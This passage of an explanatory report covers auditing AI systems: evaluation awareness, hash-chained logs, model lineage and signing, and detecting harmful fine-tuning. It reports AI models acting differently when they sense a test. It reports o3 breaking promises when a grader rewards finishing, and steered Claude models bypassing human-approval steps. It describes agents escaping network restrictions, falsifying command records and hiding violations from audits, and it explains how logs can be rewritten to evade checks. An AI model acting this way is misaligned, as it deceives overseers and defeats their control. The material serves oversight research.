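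Researchers trained two copies of the same version of o3 on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
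|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | Breaks the promise in 40% of runs | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. Neither version had gone through safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The gap is more useful because it shows that the later version's honesty depended heavily on how the grader was described in the documents.

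This method changes the weights, so it can't test the frozen file. An auditor would need the developer to train two copies of the certified model, and the results would apply to those copies. The training could also change the copies in other ways. In the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, possibly because both contained so much discussion of honesty.

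### Interfering with the signal inside the model

Researchers with access to a running model can change its internal activity without changing its weights or the prompt. This is called steering, and Anthropic has used it on several models.

1. The researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one idea. For example, one describes an AI in a simulated test and the other an AI in an ordinary conversation.
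2. They record the model's internal activity for each prompt, as long lists of numbers, and subtract one list from the other. The difference, a vector, roughly represents the idea of being tested.
3. They run the model on a set of scenarios and subtract a small multiple of the vector at every layer.
4. They compare its behaviour with and without this change.

In an early experiment in 2025, Anthropic suppressed a signal for fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

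The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 has better controls. Anthropic chose 200 scenarios in which models often mention being tested, and suppressed three vectors related to evaluation, one at a time. To see what steering does by itself, it also suppressed five meaningless vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

Only one of the three had a clear effect, the one Anthropic had built from descriptions of an AI that behaves differently when watched. Suppressing it made the model mention tests significantly less often and misbehave significantly more. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't verify and in bypassing steps that need human approval. The model often still identified the problem in its reasoning, but in its final answer it went ahead anyway or didn't mention the problem.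 Help with weapons of mass destruction stayed rare throughout.

The controls weaken this finding. Anthropic reports that the meaningless vectors changed the rate of misbehaviour by amounts "comparable or smaller", so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model in any way. These vectors had no consistent effect on how often the model mentioned tests, which makes that part of the result more convincing.

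Even a clear increase in bad behaviour could have two explanations. The system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse. If so, suppressing the signal removes a safeguard that would also work in real use, and the steered model behaves worse than the model customers would see. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to test.

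Anthropic also looks for signs that the model recognises a test without suppressing that recognition, using a program that translates the model's internal activity into text. In one case from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it, and handled the conversation well. The translated activity described a synthetic conversation that someone was grading, although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the translations described a fake environment and a test of whether the model would refuse, but the model still complied with the harmful request. Anthropic drew these examples mostly from transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often either happens.

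In Anthropic's next system card, a judging model found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it would in real use, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a paired test would measure the direction and size of the effect, which a count of affected transcripts cannot do.

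### Edits that change more than one thing

A probe works only if its two versions differ in a single detail. The sentence "This application is part of a fairness audit" announces a test, but it also mentions fairness, which the model might treat as an instruction. To check for this, the auditor can add a third version with a line such as "Please assess this application fairly". If that line lowers refusals by the same six points, the model responds to reminders about fairness, and the auditor has no evidence that it responds to tests.

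Larger edits are harder to interpret. Anthropic rewrote some of Mythos 5's training prompts to look more like real use, with more natural requests and parts of the software that customers use. The model then wrote less in a style that seemed designed to please a grader, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. But its internal signal for being graded fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must have contributed to it. Changing one feature at a time would show which ones matter, but would require many more runs.

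### When both versions look like tests

The version without the cue is supposed to represent real use, but the model may still treat it as a test. Suppose the model behaves differently only when it recognises a test, and always recognises the version with the cue as one. If it also recognises a share r of the versions without the cue, the measured gap is (1 − r) times the true one. A true gap of 30 points shrinks to 3 if the model recognises 90% of the versions without the cue. An auditor who finds a small gap therefore can't tell whether the model behaves consistently or recognised both versions as tests.

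*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

An obvious way to make a test harder to recognise is to start from real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations between customers and an older model, removed identifying details and let the new model continue them. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI used records of its staff's work with a coding assistant as a reference.

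Building a test from real material makes it harder to recognise, but doesn't remove every sign that it's a test. Anthropic built some of Mythos 5's audit scenarios from its employees' actual coding sessions. By one internal measure, these scenarios looked about as real to the model as the sessions themselves, but by two other measures they still looked markedly more like tests. The three measures agreed only weakly with each other, so it's unclear which one an auditor should rely on.

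Outside auditors also struggle to get real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share them because they are private, and has looked at public collections of chats as a substitute. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* raises the deeper objection that checking a measure of realism requires comparing it with the model's behaviour in deployment, which is what the measure was supposed to predict. This is a serious problem for rare and dangerous situations, where no deployment records exist, but it matters less for loan applications, which the lender receives every day.

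Models sometimes treat real use as a test too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT answers they sampled. In the LessWrong discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, one contributor reports that models suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and simulated use. AISI's case study explains that a test remains representative if the task itself prompts the suspicion, because the same task will prompt it in deployment. The problem arises when the suspicion comes from features that only the test has, such as an artificial environment.

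The lender can remove many of those features because it keeps the applications it has sent to reader-2. The auditor can draw 400 of last month's applications and add one sign of a test per probe, such as the announcement, rounded incomes or tidier prose. The version without the sign is then a real request. If privacy rules require her to remove the applicants' names, she should replace them with other plausible names, because a blank is itself a sign of a test.

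She can also compare each applicant's replayed score with the one the lender recorded in live use. With the same weights and settings, the scores should match on average. If the replayed applications consistently score higher, something about the replay is affecting the model, perhaps the account that sent the requests. This comparison relies on the accuracy of the lender's records, which the lender could have edited before handing them over.

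## Hash-chained logs of what a system did

The lender's records are the auditor's main evidence of what happened between March and July. They can show when the cutoff moved, which weights the lender loaded each morning and whom it refused. But the lender keeps these records itself, so the auditor needs a way to tell an entry written in May from one rewritten last week.

A hash chain gives her part of this. If entry_i is the i-th line of the log and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the hash of each line is

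h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first line has no predecessor, so the log starts from an agreed value h_0, often a row of zeros. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log.

### A four-entry log

The table shows four decisions from one morning, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

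| Entry | Decision | Stored hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 4101, score 655, approved | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| 2 | Application 4102, score 631, refused | e07b | 4f96 |
| 3 | Application 4103, score 598, refused | 52da | c8e2 |
| 4 | Application 4104, score 702, approved | b318 | 07ad |

Entry 2 records a mistake, because the lender is supposed to approve everyone who scores 620 or more. Before the auditor's visit, someone at the lender changes 631 to 611, which makes the refusal look correct.

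The auditor checks each line by hashing the previous stored hash together with the entry and comparing the result with the entry's own stored hash. If someone has edited the log, what she finds depends on how many of the stored hashes they also recomputed.

1. If the lender changed only the score, entry 2 fails. She computes 4f96, but the log has e07b.
2. If the lender also replaced e07b with 4f96, entry 2 passes and entry 3 fails, because she computes c8e2 and the log has 52da.
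3. If the lender replaced that hash too, entry 3 passes and entry 4 fails.
4. If the lender replaced all three hashes, every check passes.

The fourth option takes no special skill, and a computer can rebuild a log of a million decisions in about a minute. The only sign of the edit is that the log now ends in 07ad instead of b318. The auditor can notice this only if someone outside the lender kept a copy of b318, which is the purpose of anchoring.

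An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. A lender that deposits its latest hash at midnight can rewrite the day's entries before the deposit and anchor the version it prefers.

### AuditWeave and halo-record

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that keeps such a log for AI-assisted work. The log records six types of event: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision and a person's sign-off. Each event lists the earlier events it relied on. If a loan were refused, a reviewer could trace the decision back to reader-2's score, then to the calculation of monthly income, and finally to the payslip. The log can hold a hash of the payslip instead of the payslip itself.

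Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. That's 93 times as long but still far less than the time a model takes to answer. The time per event rose from 26.5 to 38.9 microseconds between logs of 10,000 and 100,000 events, although Nakrani calls it effectively constant. At 38.9 microseconds per event, a lender that logged six events for each of a million decisions a year would use about four minutes of computing time. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

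Nakrani also tested whether the library detects tampering. A program built a fresh log, altered it in one of four ways and ran the check. It did this 500 times for each kind of alteration, and the check caught all 2,000 alterations.

| Alteration | Why the check fails |
|---|---|
| Editing a field | The event's own hash no longer matches its content |
| Swapping two events | The links to the previous hashes and the position numbers no longer fit |
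| Deleting an event | The next event points to a hash that is gone |
| Inserting a forged event | The next genuine event still points to the event before the forgery |

Nakrani acknowledges that this result follows from the construction, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. With no misses in 500 attempts, the check probably misses fewer than 0.6% of random alterations of each kind. But someone falsifying a log would choose the alteration deliberately, and the obvious choice is to rebuild the whole chain, which the trials didn't test. Nakrani excludes this attack from the library's guarantee and leaves anchoring to future work.

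The paper also doesn't report whether any of the 500 deletions removed the last event in a log. Checking the links alone wouldn't detect that deletion, because no later event points to the missing one. If each log had 100 events and the program picked one to delete at random, about five of the 500 deletions would have removed the last event.

*halo-record* is an open-source logger for companies that sell AI agents (models that carry out tasks using other software). It records every tool call, model call, data access and approval. To hash a record, it adds the previous record's hash to it, puts all the fields into a standard form and applies SHA-256. The standard form lets the Python and TypeScript versions check each other's logs.

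Its developer, Brian Kuan, told Zorz (2026) in *Halo-record* that vendors adopt it "because it closes deals". Customers want to know what a vendor's agent did with their data, and a log they can check is more convincing than the vendor's own description. So far, though, its users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

Hash-chained logs can also raise false alarms. The documentation for *waxseal*, another open-source logger, describes a production system whose operators added fields to the hashed part of each entry. Every older entry then failed the check. *waxseal* avoids this by checking each entry against the format it was written in.

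### What a valid chain can hide

The largest gap in these logs is events that nobody recorded. If a loan officer refuses an applicant by phone and writes nothing down, the chain stays intact. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) concludes that an entry showing a violation is good evidence, assuming companies don't invent violations against themselves, but that the lack of such an entry proves little, because omitting a violation may leave no trace in the log.

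The remedy is a record that the audited party doesn't write. One option is a gateway, a separate program that every relevant action must pass through and that keeps its own log. Another is a record of the actions' effects. For example, the developer of reader-2 bills the lender for each request, so if the July bill lists 10,000 requests and the lender's log has 9,940 scores, the lender has to explain the other 60 requests. Approvals also need an independent record, because an agent's own record of them isn't evidence that a person gave them.

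Events can also go missing by accident. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found ten mechanisms in their own memory system for AI agents that they had built and connected correctly but had no effect or couldn't be observed. None raised an error. An auditor can check for missing events by sending a few applications herself and looking for them in the log later.

Entries that were false when written are harder to detect. In the example, the lender could have written 611 at the start, and the chain would have preserved it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the lowest grade for independence to an agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders and reports each month on its own exceptions, because nothing ties the report to what happened. Adding a second agent to redo the matching doesn't improve the grade if both agents use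 the same family of models and the same connections to other systems.

The paper's stronger version runs the agent in an attested enclave, signs each tool call and records it in a log with an outside witness. A simpler way to protect the lender's log would be for the developer to sign every score that reader-2 returns. The lender could then log only signed scores, so it couldn't change 631 to 611 without the developer's help. The applicant could also receive her score and the hash of her log entry with the refusal letter, which would let her challenge a false record.

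The easiest way to remove a recent entry from a log is to cut off the end. If the lender deletes the last of four entries, the first three still form a valid chain. An outside party that holds the latest hash and the number of entries will notice the deletion, but only if the lender had already anchored the deleted entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) concludes that detecting the deletion of entries written after the last anchor requires copies on another machine. The lender could send each entry to the auditor's server as it writes it, which uses more bandwidth but leaves only a few seconds in which an entry can be deleted undetected.

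A lender can also keep two valid chains and show one to the auditor and the other to the regulator. Neither reader can detect this alone, but they can by comparing the latest hashes, provided they know about each other and ask for the log at the same length.

Signatures stop an outsider from forging entries, but a lender that holds the key can rewrite the log and sign it again. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed internet standard for agents' logs, makes hash chaining mandatory and signatures optional. Some logging systems derive a new key for each entry and destroy the old one, so that an intruder who breaks in on Friday can't forge Thursday's entries. An owner who kept a copy of the first key still can. A signature on the log's latest hash adds protection against the lender only if it comes from another party or from hardware that the lender can't control.

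### Outside witnesses and public logs

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) addresses a related problem, which is that a service that dates documents could backdate one for a friend. They proposed that each certificate the service issues include a hash linking it to the earlier ones. To backdate a document, the service would then have to fit it between two certificates that other customers already held. From 1995 their company, Surety, printed its latest hash every week in the classified section of the *New York Times*. If anyone had rewritten the record, its hashes would no longer have matched those in the copies of the newspaper kept in libraries and private homes.

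The best-known modern example is Certificate Transparency. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google's sites and others. Google engineers then developed a system of public logs.

1. A log adds certificates to a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root along with the number of entries.
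2. Anyone can ask for a proof that a particular certificate is in the tree.
3. Anyone who saved an older root can ask for a proof that the older tree is the beginning of the current one.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates that they never requested.
5. Readers compare the roots they have received. Two signed roots that don't fit together prove that the log showed people different histories.

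Chrome has required evidence of logging for newly issued certificates since 2018, so an unlogged certificate is almost useless. Lending has no equivalent requirement. A lender's payment system could refuse to pay out a loan without a log entry, but a refusal involves no payment, so a regulator would have to require every refusal letter to carry proof of an entry.

A lender can use a witness without publishing its decisions. The *halo-record* witness receives only the number of records and the latest hash, which reveal nothing about individual applicants. A year of daily hashes is about 12 kilobytes. But the witness has to be independent, because a company that runs its own proves nothing to its customers. Kuan plans to pay for the project by selling a hosted witness.

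A count of 9,940 shows that the lender hasn't since removed any of those records, but it can't reveal the 60 that the lender never wrote. The project's page therefore overstates the case when it describes the witness as proof of completeness. The witness's copy also exposes changes only if someone compares it with the log.

### When more audits lead to more concealment

In the earlier examples, the auditor sets the chance of discovery. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model in which the violator can also affect it. An AI agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to hide it, for instance by rewriting its command history. The company that trains the agent chooses how often to audit and how heavily to penalise a violation.

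In a simplified version, concealment costs the agent k, a share a of actions gets an audit, an audit finds the violation with probability d, and the penalty is F. A violation then has an expected cost of

k + a × d × F.

The agent commits the violation if it gains more than that. The following invented numbers assume a penalty of 10.

| | Record left alone | Record rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of concealment (k) | 0 | 2 |
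| Chance that an audit finds the violation (d) | 90% | 10% |
| Expected cost with audits of 10% of actions | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Expected cost with audits of 50% of actions | 4.5 | 2.5 |

When the company audits 10% of actions, violators do better by leaving the record alone, and the audits catch 9% of violations. When it audits 50%, violators do better by rewriting the record. Agents that gain between 0.9 and 2.5 from a violation now stop. Those that gain more continue but rewrite their records, so the audits catch only 5% of their violations. Because the catch rate falls along with the number of violations, a company that looked only at the catch rate might conclude that the extra audits had failed.

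A heavier penalty helps as long as some evidence survives. With a penalty of 1,000 and audits of 10% of actions, the agent's expected loss from a violation with a rewritten record is 12 instead of 2.1. If rewriting destroys all the evidence, d is zero and the expected loss stays at 2, regardless of the penalty or how often the company audits. Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent only if evidence survives concealment, which is the model's main condition. The agent must also be unable to learn beforehand which actions the company will audit, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward.

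An anchored log helps meet the main condition because the agent can't alter the outside copy. Without such a log, the company has to make concealment harder or violations less rewarding. For example, it could give the agent some credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution.

Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents found ways to make a record of their commands show actions they hadn't taken, but the evidence of the main violation survived. Gans and Holden blame a weak penalty and a grader fixed in advance, rather than altered records. A disqualified agent could lose only its credit for the task, and the agents had reason to investigate the grader. However, Kuan told Zorz that, according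 to Hugging Face, investigators could retrieve only some of the logs of about 17,600 actions.

The model is theoretical and does not measure how often agents conceal violations. It also gives the company unusual power over penalties, because a developer can write a penalty of any size into an agent's training objective. Gans and Holden warn that this may not change the agent's behaviour. A regulator that fines a lender is limited by the law and by what the lender can pay, so surviving evidence matters even more in that case.

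### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists in detail what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against tampering.

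The text of Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require companies to prove that nobody altered their logs, though such proof may be useful. Some vendors claim that it does, including Containment AI in *EU AI Act Art. 12* (2026).

Under Article 19, which Mishcon's *Article 19* reproduces, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for companies that use a high-risk system, as Containment AI notes. Six months is too short for a yearly audit, because a lender that kept its logs for only the minimum could delete July's records in January, two months before the auditor returned.

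Technical standards may add more detail. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft from the European and international standards bodies, lists checks for tampering among the things that logging "can" involve, but it requires organisations to identify what their logs need to protect integrity and confidentiality. A second draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, has a clause on log protection. Its description of traceability is closely relevant to audit drift, because the logs should let an authority verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market. A log could do this only if it recorded the version in use, for example as a hash of the weights and settings.

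Neither standard was final in June, when Smith (2026) reviewed their status in *Two standards, one architecture*. CEN lists planned publication dates in May and June 2027, about half a year before the rules start to apply to credit scoring.

### Privacy and deletion

A permanent log of loan decisions conflicts with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies may keep personal data and lets people demand its deletion in many cases. A legal duty to keep a record can override such a demand, so the lender may be able to refuse while the AI Act requires the log. Once the duty ends, the lender may have to delete the entry, which breaks the chain at that point. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft international standard expects companies to decide who may delete logs and doesn't require them to keep every log indefinitely.

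One solution is to put only hashes in the chain. The lender stores each decision in an ordinary database and logs its hash. When the lender has to delete an applicant's record, it removes the record from the database and leaves the hash, so the chain still passes every check.

A plain hash can still reveal personal data if someone guesses the record and checks the guess against the hash. As with the loan decisions in a Merkle tree, each record needs its own random number, which the lender must delete along with the record. Even then, the remaining entry may show when someone applied or which branch handled the case. Under the GDPR, data that someone can still link to a person generally counts as personal data, so hashing alone doesn't settle the legal question. *halo-record* also keeps a redacted summary beside each hash, but its redaction looks for common patterns of personal data and could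 miss unusual ones.

Another solution is to encrypt each entry and later destroy its key. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives a separate key for every event from a shared key that covers a longer period. Anyone with the shared key can recompute a deleted event key, so the operator also has to destroy or re-encrypt the shared key material. Other records from the same period may need new keys first. The paper doesn't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, because compliance depends on the country, the remaining metadata and the company's retention rules.

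Either method gives a dishonest lender an excuse to remove evidence. The lender could delete the records of 40 wrongly refused women the week before an audit and claim it was complying with privacy rules. The chain can reveal this if every deletion adds a new entry with the date, the reason and the position of the deleted record. An auditor could then look for a sudden rise in deletions and ask for the matching requests from applicants. Bhardwaj and colleagues include a similar feature, which issues a tamper-evident receipt when a system erases someone's data.

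She still can't calculate a refusal gap from the hashes of deleted records. If the lender has to delete July's records before she returns in March, she could visit in December, count the approvals and refusals for men and women, and sign the totals. The totals contain far less personal data than the records, and the lender can add them to the chain before it deletes anything.

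## Signed snapshots of a model's history

If the lender logs the hash of reader-2's weights every day, the auditor can see in July that the model has changed since March. She can't see what the developer did to it, or whether the new model came from the one she tested. To find out, she needs a lineage record, in which the developer lists every checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one moment of training) that it keeps and where each one came from.

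### Walking back to the audited model

Each entry contains hashes of the checkpoint, its parent, and the data and code used to produce the checkpoint from that parent, along with the time and the developer's signature. The table shows an invented history of reader-2, with hashes shortened to four characters. The auditor tested checkpoint d27e in March.

| Checkpoint | Parent | Training data | Date |
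|---|---|---|---|
| 3fa0 | None | General text | 10 January |
| 81c6 | 3fa0 | Loan statements | 12 February |
| d27e | 81c6 | Corrections to unfair scores | 2 March |
| 6b19 | d27e | Spring repayment data | 20 May |

In July she obtains the hash of the model in use, for example from an enclave, and works backwards.

1. She finds the entry with that hash and checks its signature.
2. She checks that the entry was already in the log when the developer last anchored it with an outside party.
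3. She reads the parent's hash and repeats both checks on the parent's entry.
4. She stops at d27e, or at a checkpoint with no parent.

She reaches d27e from 6b19 in one step. Her March findings may still be out of date, but she knows which data and code to examine.

Suppose the model in use has the hash f405, which appears nowhere in the record. When she asks, the developer produces an entry dated 2 June that lists 81c6 as the parent. The walk goes from f405 to 81c6 to 3fa0 and never passes d27e. Lenders are therefore using an undeclared branch that never received the March corrections. The entry was missing from the log that the developer anchored on 30 June, so the developer must have added it after that, despite the 2 June date.

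*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes research systems that keep such records. One of them, GovernAI, stores models' ancestry and branches in an append-only ledger.

A developer can also lie about a snapshot's parent. It could falsely enter d27e as the parent of f405, and the signature would still be valid. Comparing the hashes wouldn't reveal this, because a child's hash bears no resemblance to its parent's. To check the claim, the auditor could rerun the training step or compare the two sets of weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test of descent that needs only the weights. The test looks for resemblance specific to one checkpoint, because even models from separate training runs share some patterns.

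### What a signature covers

Most model signing today covers a model's files but not their history. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A program hashes every file in a model, including the weights and the configuration, and signs the list of hashes. The user's program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Because one signature covers the whole list, nobody can pair the genuine weights with an altered configuration without being detected. Fields for the training data and model version were still only planned in June 2025.

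The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A producer can claim that a model has a certain hash, that it was made from certain inputs by a certain process, or that it has a certain property, such as a test score. If a signed claim turns out to be false, customers can stop trusting that producer.

CoSAI wants producers to sign a model as early as possible, and to sign again whenever they fine-tune or compress it. If they wait until publication to sign, an insider could alter the file after training, and the signature would cover the altered file. Google (2025) says that signing during training protects users only if nobody has compromised the training machines.

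CoSAI goes too far in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signature could equally help a customer prove who released a faulty model.

NVIDIA signs every model version in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with the model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically at upload. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up signature checks by hand when they download models to serve them.

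The signed file is often not the one people run. Many users run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in perhaps 4 bits instead of 16 and usually comes from someone other than the developer. That person can sign the copy, but could just as easily sign one with a hidden backdoor. To show that the copy was made faithfully from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

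Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether outsiders could reproduce the files in 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories for GGUF, a popular format. None of the repositories recorded the software environment that produced the file. Liu and Tsai then tried four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. From the published details alone, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files. After adding only a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the weights, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on ordinary Intel-type processors.

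*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records. These cover, in order, the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so a lender could trace a single score back to the training data. But in the March draft, the record of the weights has no field for a parent model, so it would not show that f405 had branched from 81c6. For quantized copies, the draft lets users accept small errors in each layer, and Liu and Tsai warn that a targeted edit can stay below such a limit.

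### Recording every training update

Training may update a model's weights thousands of times between two saved checkpoints. Liu Hung Ming (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, recorded every update for some very small networks that learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart or to swing up a jointed pendulum. For each task, Liu trained three variants from eight random starting points, which gave 7,200 update records.

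The record of each update contains the step number, a hash of the gradient (the calculation that determines the update) and hashes of the weights before and after the update. The "after" hash of one update should equal the "before" hash of the next. These records and the records of every move in the simulated tasks form a hash chain.

Liu insists on separating two checks. The first recomputes the chain to show whether anyone edited the record afterwards. The second, replay, feeds the recorded moves back into the simulator, which must produce exactly the same positions and rewards. Nearly 2.9 million replayed moves matched.

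Replay here reruns the simulation, which confirms that the cart would have moved as recorded, but it doesn't rerun the training or recompute any weights. A dishonest developer could put the hashes of some other model's weights into the ledger before chaining it, and both checks would still pass. Liu acknowledges that neither check can establish that the recording program logged what actually happened.

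An early version of the ledger could give different hashes to two runs with the same updates, because its update hash covered a counter and a label that had no effect on the training. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number, the gradient hash and the two weight hashes. The fix also made it possible to confirm that running the recording software during training hadn't changed the resulting networks.

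If a hash leaves out a field, anyone can edit that field without changing the hash. A developer could therefore keep two hashes for each update, one of the essential fields to compare runs and one of the whole record to detect edits.

Even a perfect ledger wouldn't describe what a model has learned. Liu summarised two of the networks as simple rules, which overlapped substantially. Yet in new situations with two possible moves, the networks chose the same move only 51.4% of the time.

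### A public model with the wrong checkpoints

Comparing hashes can expose a faulty history even without a ledger or signature. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) used Pythia, a family of models whose makers published checkpoints from throughout training, to study how language models develop. Before each experiment, a program hashed the weights and required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash.

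One published version of Pythia-2.8B failed because its files were labeled as different stages of training but contained identical weights. A separate community report found the same weights at every checkpoint from the start to step 6,300. Xun's study compares steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so those files would have made the model appear to learn nothing over that period.

The files loaded normally and had the right size. A signature wouldn't have helped if the publisher had signed the wrong files, but checking for duplicates required only the hashes. Xun switched to a version with sound weights and recorded the incident in a log chained with MD5, an older hash function. MD5 is good enough to catch accidental changes, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest developer, because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

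### Proving how a model was trained

A developer that writes its own history can leave out a whole training run. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips used for training keep part of the record, with built-in software that occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights in memory. Inspectors would read the logs of a sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a training history that accounted for each fingerprint. The inspectors could then rerun parts of that history. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to a secret one. Shavit designed the scheme to enforce rules on very large training runs, and it depends on inspectors knowing who owns the chips and being able to detect tampering.

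*OVIG* (2026) also relies on rerunning training. The developer commits in advance to the starting weights, the data and the training rules. A committee can then work out which data belongs to each step and repeat that step, but it needs access to the data.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and is common in credit scoring. A valid proof shows that the developer has a dataset from which the training procedure produces the committed model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to language models and requires the developer to commit to the data and the course of training beforehand.

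Proving every step of training is still impractical for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion parameters. The system covers only a method that trains a small set of added weights, and a full training run has millions of steps. In June 2026 they proposed proving a sample of steps instead.

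1. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the model's design.
2. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results, and an outside device hashes the traffic between its machines.
3. The auditor picks a step. The developer reruns it and proves that the results match the published roots and the observed traffic.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or up to $10 million for a $100 million run. The word "possible" in the title refers to a design that hasn't been built yet. They expect a working prototype to take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are important in current frontier models.

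Sampling also works less well for training than for answers, because a few training steps can matter a lot. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model of any size. If a developer slipped one undeclared document into each of 250 steps out of a million, 300 random checks would have about a 7% chance of hitting any of those steps.

### Comparing two checkpoints

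An auditor with two successive checkpoints can study the change between them. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that looks for signs that someone has fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It doesn't need the training data or any answers from the model.

1. The auditor fine-tunes copies of the original model on known data. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them and some to do harmless tasks.
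2. She subtracts the original weights from each copy's weights. Averaging the differences gives a typical harmful change, μ_C, and a typical non-harmful change, μ_N.
3. She subtracts the original weights from the unknown checkpoint's weights and finds the mixture γ_C × μ_C + γ_N × μ_N that fits the result best, with neither number below zero.
4. The score is γ_C/(γ_C + γ_N). If γ_C is 0.3 and γ_N is 0.9, the score is 0.25.

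The score rises with the share of harmful training examples, though the two aren't the same quantity. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between them was at least 0.986.

The table shows how well the scores separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

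| Test | TRACE |
|---|---|
| Same kind of data as the reference copies | 0.911 |
| Same harmful requests, with compliance or refusal as the lesson | 0.988 |
| A different collection of harmful data | 1.000 |
| Newly assembled data | 0.9998 |
| Backdoors, with the original references | 0.232 |
| Backdoors, with backdoored references added | 0.721 |

The second row shows that TRACE responds to what the model learned to do with harmful requests, not just to their presence in the data. The result was at least 0.995 even when only 5% of the examples taught harmful compliance, and it reached 1.000 at 10%.

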